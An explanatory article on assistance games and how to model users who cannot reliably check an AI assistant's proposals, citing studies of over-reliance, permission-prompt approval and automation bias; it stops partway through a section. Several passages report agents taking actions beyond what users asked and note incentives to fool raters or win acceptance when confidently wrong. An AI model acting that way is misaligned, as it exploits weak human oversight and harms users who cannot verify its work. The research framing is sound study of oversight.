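# Assistance games with users who cannot reliably check proposals

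## What an assistance game is and what it assumes about the user's judgement

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI assistant working for a user. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the user knows, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the user's behaviour while helping to achieve it. The model comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and is an alternative to giving an AI system a fixed objective. It fits tools in which the assistant proposes an edit, a plan or a design and the user accepts or rejects it. Users of such tools often cannot tell whether a proposal is good, and the early versions of the model did not account for this.

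A coding assistant that has traced a slow login page to its cause can offer a small patch of ten lines in one file, or a large refactor that reorganises code across forty files and should make the whole program easier to maintain. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) uses the same contrast between a refactor that may improve the code more but take too much effort to inspect, and a patch that achieves less but is easier to verify. If the user rejects the refactor, they may not want one, or they may want one but not have an afternoon to read forty files, and the assistant sees the same click in both cases.

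### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. Its parts, with the coding assistant filled in, are these:

- A state s describes the world at one moment, here the code as it stands.
- Each player has a set of actions. The assistant can offer a change; the user can accept it, reject it or edit the code by hand.
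- A transition rule T(s′ | s, a_U, a_A) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state, the user's action a_U and the assistant's action a_A.
- The goal θ fixes what the user values. It can be a single number or something much richer: Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that in a coding task θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.
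- The shared reward R(s, a_U, a_A; θ) scores each step for both players. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.
- The prior P₀(s₀, θ) gives the probability of each starting state and goal before play begins. Both players know it.

The game begins with a draw of θ from the prior, and only the user sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. The assistant's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ or on a running score that would reveal θ.

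### From behaviour to belief

What the assistant has instead of θ is a belief b(θ), a probability for every possible goal, which starts at the prior. When the user takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_new(θ) = b(θ) · π(a | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) · π(a | s, θ′)

The term π(a | s, θ) is the assistant's model of the user. It is the probability that a user with goal θ would take action a in state s. After observing an action, the assistant assigns more probability to goals that made the action likely and less to the rest. When the user's actions are answers to proposals, π is a response model, the assumed probability of each answer given the goal and the proposal.

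An example with invented numbers shows how much the assistant's inference depends on the acceptance rates it assumes. Suppose the user has one of two equally likely goals, tidy code or a quick fix. The assistant assumes that users who want tidy code accept the refactor 90% of the time, and users who want a quick fix accept it 10% of the time. A single rejection then lowers the probability that the user wants tidy code from 50% to 10%. But suppose that changing forty files puts off almost everyone, so that the true acceptance rates are 20% and 5%. The correct probability after a rejection is then about 46%, so the assistant should have learned almost nothing from it.

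### Turning two players into one

A two-player game is hard to solve because each player's best action depends on the other's policy. The usual approach is to hold the user's policy fixed, which makes the user part of the assistant's environment. After the assistant acts, each possible response from the user has a known probability that depends on θ. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which one agent acts step by step, sees only part of the state, and chooses actions based on its belief about the rest. Here the hidden part is θ, and the assistant learns about it by observing the user's actions.

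*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to assistants built on language models and notes that solving the POMDP gives optimal assistance only with respect to the user model. The assistant uses that model both to predict what the user will do with a proposal and to interpret what the user did. Since the assistant never observes the goal θ, it has to interpret all its evidence about the goal using the user model π, and nothing else in the calculation can correct a wrong π. A designer can reduce this problem by treating some facts about the user as unknown and including them in the assistant's belief alongside the goal, as Zhu and colleagues do. The assistant can then learn which kind of user it has, but only from among the kinds the designer included.

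Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a different reduction, which keeps the user as a player. In it, a coordinator sets both players' policies before the user learns θ. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The result is useful for theory, but it presumes that someone can program the user, which they call clearly infeasible in reality.

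### What the first models assumed about the user

The framework has two predecessors, which treat the user differently. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what they called hidden-goal Markov decision processes. The assistant sees the world and all the user's actions but not the user's goal, which comes from a finite list, such as the folders in which someone might save a file. The definition treats the user's policy as part of the environment and says it "need not be optimal in any sense". In practice the assistant has to estimate that policy, so Fern and colleagues first assumed that the user was nearly rational (the closer an action is to optimal, the more likely the user is to take it), then used observed behaviour to correct the estimate.

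The performance guarantees require a stricter model, which is close to the proposal setting. At each step the assistant prepares one helper action, such as opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. The user always accepts the help if it suits the goal, and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Under these rules, the assistant does very well by simply offering the action most likely to suit the user's goal. If the user declines, the assistant can rule out every goal that the offer would have suited, and every goal that doesn't fit what the user did instead. The user's action was no more likely to suit the goal than the offer was, so these two steps together eliminate at least half the probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the user can decline at most ten offers before the assistant knows the goal.

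The halving argument holds only if every rejection is reliable evidence about the user's goal. If a user who wants the refactor rejects it because it is long, the assistant rules out the true goal, and Bayes' rule cannot restore a goal once its probability is zero. Fern and colleagues tested their assistants in settings where users rarely make this kind of mistake. In one experiment, twelve graduate students walked through a grid of rooms while an assistant opened doors for them, and they could see at a glance whether an open door was the right one. The assistant cut the number of actions they needed by more than half, while opening doors at random would have cut it by a quarter.

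Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version, in which the user knows that the assistant is learning and has a reason to teach it. In their example, the user makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose the user values each staple at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is worth 1.02 in the first round, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot assumes the user is simply maximising first-round reward, it will infer a strong preference from two staples and make ninety more, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each, the robot will make fifty of each, worth 50. The user therefore does better overall by accepting 0.02 less in the first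 round to show the robot that the preference is slight.

So the meaning of even a flawless user's action depends on the assistant's assumptions about why people act. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove a stronger version of this for a restricted class of games: an assistant that reads the user's actions as teaching can identify the goal in one step, while there is a limit to how well standard inference can do. They tested the theory on a simple block-building task.

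The original cooperative model assumed a user who knows the goal, sees the situation and acts well on both. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes human rationality as an assumption of that model and shows how to relax it. The assumption that the user is well informed still appears in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In these games, the human observes the hidden state of the world, while the assistant observes only what the human does.

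### Proposals, and two ways to get them wrong

In Zhu and colleagues' proposal setting, the user has a current state s and the assistant offers another state s̃. If the user accepts, s̃ becomes the current state; if the user rejects, s stays. A proposal is good if V_θ(s̃) is greater than V_θ(s), where V_θ(s) is the value of state s to a user with goal θ. Zhu and colleagues instead write φ for the goal and use θ for the user's ability to evaluate.

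A user can err by rejecting a good proposal or by accepting a bad one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies of how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. They also point out that the rate at which people agree with an AI system cannot reveal either error, because agreement counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Experimenters solve this problem by setting tasks with known answers. An assistant in an assistance game has no known answers to check against, because whether its proposal was good depends on θ, which it is still trying to learn. It can only estimate how often its user errs, and to do that it needs some account of why the user errs.

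The mildest cause of error is a random slip. The user knows what the refactor is worth but hits the wrong button or answers carelessly. Most work on assistance games models slips with a Boltzmann-rational user, who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βv), where v is the option's value and β is a sharpness parameter. Mistakes therefore become rarer as more is at stake. The slips are otherwise random, so they average out over many comparable proposals.

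Inspection cost is a different problem, because the user could judge the refactor in an afternoon but doesn't spend the time and falls back on a default response. Zhu and colleagues assume that the larger the change, the more likely this default is to be rejection. Another user might accept large changes without checking them. If the assistant offers the same forty files again, it will probably get the same default response and learn little about the goal. It might learn a good deal by offering a tenth of the change.

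Users may also accept a bad proposal because they cannot see all the relevant facts. Suppose the refactor breaks a nightly billing job in company code the user cannot access. The tests pass, and the user reads every line carefully and accepts. More effort or a smaller proposal would have helped only if it had revealed the billing job. Users will accept equally often whether or not they care about billing, so the acceptance should not change the assistant's belief about whether this user cares. An assistant that assumes the user saw the damage will conclude that the user does not mind it, and will become more certain with each further acceptance. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that past analysis had assumed that both players see the full state of the world, which rules out this cause of mistaken acceptance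 by definition.

### Why a shared reward does not settle the matter

Part of the appeal of assistance games is that the assistant gains nothing by flattery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people rate a model's outputs and training favours outputs that earn high ratings, even if they earn them by fooling the raters. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on anyone's feedback. A click on "accept" is evidence about θ but does not itself add to the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a similar formal argument: under stated assumptions, if an agent treats user-provided data only as evidence about the intended reward, its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative.

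That argument seems right, but it covers only the assistant's incentives. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out principles for beneficial machines. One makes the realisation of human preferences the machine's only objective, and another says that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". A shared reward satisfies the first principle but does not improve the behaviour the assistant learns from. A user who cannot read forty files still cannot read them when the assistant shares their reward. The assistant maximises the reward it expects under its belief, which may differ from the true reward, so a wrong response model leads it to pursue the wrong goal even though it shares the user's reward. Because a proposal takes effect only if the user accepts it, an assistant that is confidently wrong about θ still has an incentive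 to get its proposal accepted.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a wrong user model does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they choose those biases to do damage. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold, better user models would be worth the effort.

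*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a robot that misjudges which options a person had can do worse than learn imprecisely. In the extreme case, it can update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. A coding assistant risks this kind of error if it assumes that the user weighed the refactor against the patch when the user never opened the refactor. A poor model of the user can also make an assistant worse than no assistant at all. This sometimes happened in the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) when the assistant treated the simulated person as a slightly noisy expert, although that person was still learning which options were rewarding.

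## Finding out how users respond to proposals they cannot check

A response model requires measurements of how often users accept bad proposals and how often they reject good ones. Many of the recent measurements come from experiments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by running commands, sending messages or editing files. Agents often ask the user's permission before a consequential action, so each request is a small proposal. Other experiments give doctors diagnostic advice that is sometimes wrong.

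### Answering an agent's requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request itself. One group of volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description. Another saw the user's original restriction and a statement of what the action would do, linked to the earlier steps behind it.

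In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one of three groups, 34 participants had to approve or deny every action.

The AI company Anthropic describes a much larger test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

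People also have to judge work that an agent has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant checked some answers with an ordinary log of the agent's steps and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

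| Study and condition | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 86.4% | not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, ordinary log | 11 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
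| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

(The counts in the last two rows follow from the averages in the paper.)

Wherever both rates are known, people accepted bad proposals more often than they rejected good ones. Across the studies, they accepted between 24% and 86% of bad proposals, and much of that spread probably comes from how the studies were set up. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had only to review proposals, and half of those were bad. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use. But they were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published its 86% figure to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Despite these caveats, 86% looks like a better starting guess than 24%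 for routine prompts.

A different caution applies to Yan's 40%, because "bad" there means outside the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some of them may well have been glad of the call, in which case their approvals would be evidence about the goal θ rather than errors.

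The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment did not help participants catch more errors, but it made them more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were 12 participants, but it is a reason not to use reported confidence as a measure of accuracy.

### Advice to people with their own opinion

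Doctors usually form their own view of a case, so experimenters can compare their judgments with and without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

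Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Those who could consult sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The gap between the scores therefore understates how much bad advice influences the physicians who read it.

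Doctors also sometimes reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of diagnosing a disease of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

A high rate of deference can be sensible. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 79% of those cases. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians switched, but in only 32% of the cases where they did not.

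Users can also agree with an AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI was wrong and the doctors saw its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its error in an estimated 56% of cases. When the suggestions were hidden, the doctors still made the same mistake as the AI in 39% of cases. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, and counting every match as overreliance would have overstated the influence of the advice about threefold.

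### When people default to yes, and when to no

A user who does not check a proposal still has to answer it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it, makes the user more likely to accept, while status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, makes rejection more likely.

Users are more likely to accept requests after a long run of them. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some users stop answering altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval, which users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit,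 fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Developers in an earlier interview study, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises, described their oversight as spot-checking.

Fatigue can't be the only cause, though. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The comparison is loose, because people with rules saw only the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask". Still, it is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

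In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered hard questions in science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Users of a coding assistant may get such evidence quickly if a patch crashes the program, but a refactor that makes the code harder to maintain may not cause trouble for months.

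What people hear about the assistant also shifts the default. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images with help from an AI that was wrong on one type of image. In the first phase, participants made errors on 13% of those images if they had heard that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% if they had heard that it was "80% correct", and 29% if they had heard nothing. A response model fitted under one description of the assistant may therefore not be accurate under another.

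Evidence on how a proposal's size affects users' approval is weak and conflicting. Zhu and colleagues assume that users reject larger changes more often, but they base this on a 1988 paper by Samuelson and Zeckhauser about status quo bias and on work about cognitive load, not on measured approvals of AI proposals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the opposite tendency, that people are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, workflow length made little difference. Volunteers with a chronological log approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests that came at the end of 12-step workflows, and 19 of 60 in shorter ones.

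Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This is consistent with users rejecting larger proposals more often, since a plan is larger than a command, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may read it more carefully. Isolating the effect of size would require offering people the same change in a small and a large version, and none of these studies did that.

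The default may depend on what happens if the user says no. This is a guess, but it fits most of these results. Refusing a permission prompt delays work the user wants done, whereas refusing an unrequested refactor leaves a working program as it was. If the guess is right, the same person could approve commands and dismiss large edits without reading either.

Knowledge of the subject made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice, and in the ear study professors switched to the AI's answer less often than junior doctors did (66% against 80%). Claude Code users, however, give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience with the tool, according to an Anthropic usage study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users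 did not step in much more often than new ones.

### Why skipping the check can be rational

None of this requires users to be lazy or confused. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a fully rational worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort s to spend checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The net value of checking is

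Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) · [(b + ℓ) · p_w − C_w] · φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the probability that the AI is right, so 1 − p_a is the probability that there is an error. The detection function φ(s) is the probability that the worker finds the error with effort s. It is zero with no effort and rises with diminishing returns. The square bracket is the value of catching an error. The worker then makes a second attempt, which adds a cost C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. Success brings a benefit b and avoids a loss ℓ. The last term, C_v(s), is the cost of checking, and each further unit of effort adds at least as much to it as the one before. If the first bit of effort adds more cost than expected benefit, so does any larger amount, and the best choice is not to check.

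If redoing the task lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5, then with the paper's illustrative values of b = 8, ℓ = 6 and p_w = 0.75, catching an error raises the payoff by 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, catching every error would add an average of 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task, so a check that lowers the payoff by 1 is worthwhile if it finds more than about 36% of the errors. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check would add only 0.4, which is less than the 1 lost by checking, so the worker should skip it. Designers should therefore expect sensible users to accept more proposals unchecked as the assistant improves.

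Workers in the model do the task by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. Their expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so they do best by always or never delegating. A small change in skill can therefore switch a worker from never delegating to always delegating. Huang and colleagues also let workers misjudge the AI. Workers who overestimate its accuracy check too little, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such misjudgements can persist when nobody reveals the right answers.

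The model covers only part of the proposal setting. Its checks never raise a false alarm, so it cannot account for the endoscopists who rejected correct advice. It also assumes that someone has to do the task, but a user who is offered a refactor can leave the code as it is. If that user expects most refactors to do more harm than good, rejecting them unread may be the best use of limited time, just as accepting proposals unread may be for the worker.

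### What to record before modelling a user

Products already log how often users click "accept", and it is tempting to fit a response model to that. The trouble is that the number mixes three unknowns:

acceptance rate = g · a_good + (1 − g) · a_bad

Let g be the share of proposals that are good, and let a_good and a_bad be the rates at which users accept good and bad ones. Claude Code's 97% acceptance rate could come from perfect judges who receive good commands 97% of the time (g = 0.97, a_good = 1, a_bad = 0), or from users who approve 97% of everything without looking (a_good = a_bad = 0.97). An acceptance proves that the command was good in the first case but is no evidence of it in the second. Anthropic could tell that its testers were closer to the second case only because it had planted commands it knew were bad.

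A falling acceptance rate can be a good sign. Volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt approved 73% of all requests and were 1.7 times as likely to approve a good request as a bad one. Those who saw organised evidence approved only 55%, but were about 3.6 times as likely to approve a good request as a bad one, so their approval indicated more reliably that a request was good.

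The designer should first record how accurately users judge proposals of known quality. The sample has to include good proposals as well as bad ones, since a user who rejects everything will catch every error. Anthropic's method is safe to copy because it changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Bad proposals should be as rare as they are in real use, and the designer should note where in the session each one came, because detection fell so far after 50 prompts. Asking some users for their own answer before they see the proposal also helps distinguish those it influenced from those who already agreed with it.

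A proposal's quality is hard to know in advance when it depends on the user's goal. A test designer can plant proposals that are bad under any plausible goal, such as deleting a production database, or can assign participants a goal. Blatantly bad proposals are easier to score, but users' responses to them reveal little about whether they would notice that a competent refactor isn't what they want.

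The next thing to log is how long users spend on each decision. A very short time can show that a user did not check a proposal properly. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided every action took about 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, and nobody can read forty files in that time. A long time is much weaker evidence that the user checked well. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to data on one clinician who read chest X-rays with AI help, as an illustration rather than a test of the theory. They estimated that the clinician spent 107 seconds per case on checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

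Finally, the designer should record the size of each proposal, measured by how much someone would have to read to judge it. The length of the prompt is a poor guide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a one-line command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The designer could test whether large proposals make these users more or less likely to approve by offering the same change whole to some users and in parts to others, with quality held fixed.

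## Choosing a model of how the user responds

A designer who has measured how often users accept good and bad proposals still needs a response model for proposals nobody has tested. The simplest model has one parameter and assumes that the user can judge every proposal. Richer models allow for users who fall back on a default response, skip checks, have a competing idea of their own or misremember things, but each addition gives the assistant something else to learn.

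### The Boltzmann rule

Write ΔV for the gain a proposal would bring, V_θ(s̃) − V_θ(s). A Boltzmann-rational user who can only accept or reject will accept with probability

P(accept) = σ(βΔV), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. If β is 1, the user accepts a proposal worth 2 about 88% of the time and a proposal worth −2 about 12%. If β is 0, the user accepts any proposal half the time, and as β grows, the user approaches perfect judgement.

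Under this model, the user accepts bad proposals at most half the time, whatever the value of β. The model therefore cannot reproduce the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. An assistant that assumed this model would have to conclude that the testers wanted those commands.

A problem with the Boltzmann model is that it assumes the user already knows what every proposal is worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that people who are still learning would need perfect estimates of each action's value to follow the Boltzmann rule perfectly, so the rule does not describe bounded rationality. In the coding example, a Boltzmann user has in effect read all forty files, and errs only when choosing which button to click.

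The rule's predictions also depend on how the designer counts responses. If a proposal is worth nothing to the user, adding a second reject button with the same effect as the first lowers the predicted chance of acceptance from a half to a third. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this in their block-building example by treating equivalent actions as one.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats systematic biases as random noise. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two outputs, and they vary β from one comparison to the next:

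β_new = σ(k(t − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the person's answer. The threshold t and steepness k control how β falls as D rises. When the biased answer won three out of four comparisons in the training data, models trained with this adjustment preferred biased answers less often than models trained the standard way.

This is a good way to discount evidence already received, but it is less useful for predicting a response. Lowering β moves the predicted acceptance rate towards 50% and can never take it to 86%. Because D depends on the person's answer, the adjusted probabilities of accepting and rejecting may not add up to one.

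### Adding a default response

A better model gives the user a default, q, which is the probability of each response when the user puts in no effort. Departing from the default takes thought, so the user weighs the value of a better response against the cost of that thought. Zhu and colleagues take this approach from work by Ortega and Braun on bounded rationality. The user chooses response probabilities p(a) to maximise

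Σ_a p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the response. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q and is zero when the two are equal. A larger κ reduces the penalty for departing from the default.

The probabilities have to sum to one, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier m for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

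U(a) − (1/κ)[log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1] − m = 0

and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = q(a) exp(κU(a)) · exp(−κm − 1)

The last factor is the same for every response and makes the probabilities sum to one, so p(a) is proportional to q(a)exp(κU(a)). This distribution is the only maximum, provided the default gives every response a nonzero probability.

With two responses, accepting is worth V_θ(s̃) and rejecting is worth V_θ(s). Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms leaves

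P(accept) = σ(κΔV + λ), where λ = log(q(accept)/q(reject))

λ is the log-odds that the user's default response, the one given without thinking, is yes. It is positive for a user who tends to say yes by default and negative for one who tends to say no. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann rule, so a Boltzmann user's default response is equally likely to be yes or no.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows what the extra parameter can capture. Suppose, for simplicity, that good requests were worth 1 and bad ones −1. The volunteers who saw a conventional prompt accepted 91.7% of good requests and 55% of bad ones, which gives κ ≈ 1.1 and λ ≈ 1.3. For those who saw organised evidence, κ ≈ 1.5 and λ ≈ 0.3. On this reading, the evidence made people more sensitive to quality and weakened their tendency to accept by default, from a rate of about 79% to about 58%. The exact figures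 depend on the assumed values, but λ must be positive for the conventional prompt whatever the values, because those volunteers accepted bad requests more than half the time.

A second line of theory, rational inattention, leads to nearly the same formula. In these models, the user doesn't know the true situation, and getting information takes effort in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, credit Matějka and McKay with the resulting choice rule. The default in this rule is the user's own average rate of choosing each response, which depends on what the user expects, rather than a fixed habit. A user who comes to expect good proposals would lean further towards acceptance, so a λ measured before the assistant improves could be out of date afterwards.

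### When the default is to reject

Zhu and colleagues use the default to represent evaluability. They set

λ = −αg(d)

where d is the distance between the proposal and the current state, α ≥ 0 is the strength of the penalty, and g is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. With ρ = α/κ, the response model becomes

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

The user is more likely to accept than reject only if the gain exceeds ρg(d). Take κ = 1, g(d) = d² and ρ = 0.3, the value of ρ in the hardest of Zhu and colleagues' main simulations. The user has a 67% chance of accepting a patch at distance 1 worth 1, but only a 31% chance of accepting a refactor at distance 4 worth 4, because the refactor's penalty is 4.8. If the assistant could divide the refactor into four equal steps, each worth 1, the user would accept each step 67% of the time.

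This model describes people who reject what is hard to check. λ is never above zero, so the user accepts bad proposals less than half the time, as under the Boltzmann rule. The model therefore cannot describe people who accept proposals without checking them. People approve most of the permission prompts they see, so the default has the wrong sign for that setting.

Even for users who do reject large changes, the formula wrongly assumes that distance makes acceptance less likely without making the user worse at judging a proposal's value. The log-odds of accepting a refactor worth 4 and an equally large one worth −4 differ by 8κ, the same as for two one-line edits with those values. But someone who cannot read forty files should find the two refactors much harder to tell apart than the two edits. One repair would be to let κ fall as d rises, so that the response to a very large proposal approaches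 the default regardless of the proposal's value.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of distance probably depends on the task, and suggest that for code it might reflect how the parts of a program depend on each other. Their simulated users follow the formula exactly, so the simulations can show what would happen if people behaved this way, but they don't test whether people do.

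### When the default is to accept

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models the opposite case. A machine announces an action, and the human either allows it or overrides it with another. The human overrides only if their own best action beats the machine's by more than c_o, a penalty for overriding that represents the wish to delegate. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes a detour that adds two steps, and the passenger may allow it because saving two steps is not worth the trouble of taking the wheel.

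The human in Çelikok and colleagues' model is deterministic and accepts whenever ΔV ≥ −c_o, where ΔV is the value of the machine's action minus the value of the human's best alternative. With Boltzmann noise added, the probability of acceptance is σ(κ(ΔV + c_o)), which is the default-response formula with a positive λ = κc_o.

The difference between the two models comes partly from the interface. A user who ignores a suggested refactor keeps the old code, while a passenger who ignores the car's announcement of a detour gets the detour. A designer who isn't sure which way users lean can write λ = λ₀ − αg(d) and let both λ₀ and α take either sign. A positive λ₀ describes a general tendency to accept proposals, and a negative α describes people who defer more as proposals get harder to check.

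Making λ positive still means assuming that the user knows what the proposal is worth. The passenger notices the detour and puts up with it, whereas Anthropic's testers approved commands they would presumably have stopped if they had read them.

### Users who check only some of the time

Unchecked acceptance needs either a positive λ or a model in which the user sometimes does not look. Let c be the probability that the user checks the proposal and u the probability of accepting it unread. Then

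P(accept) = c · σ(κΔV) + (1 − c) · u

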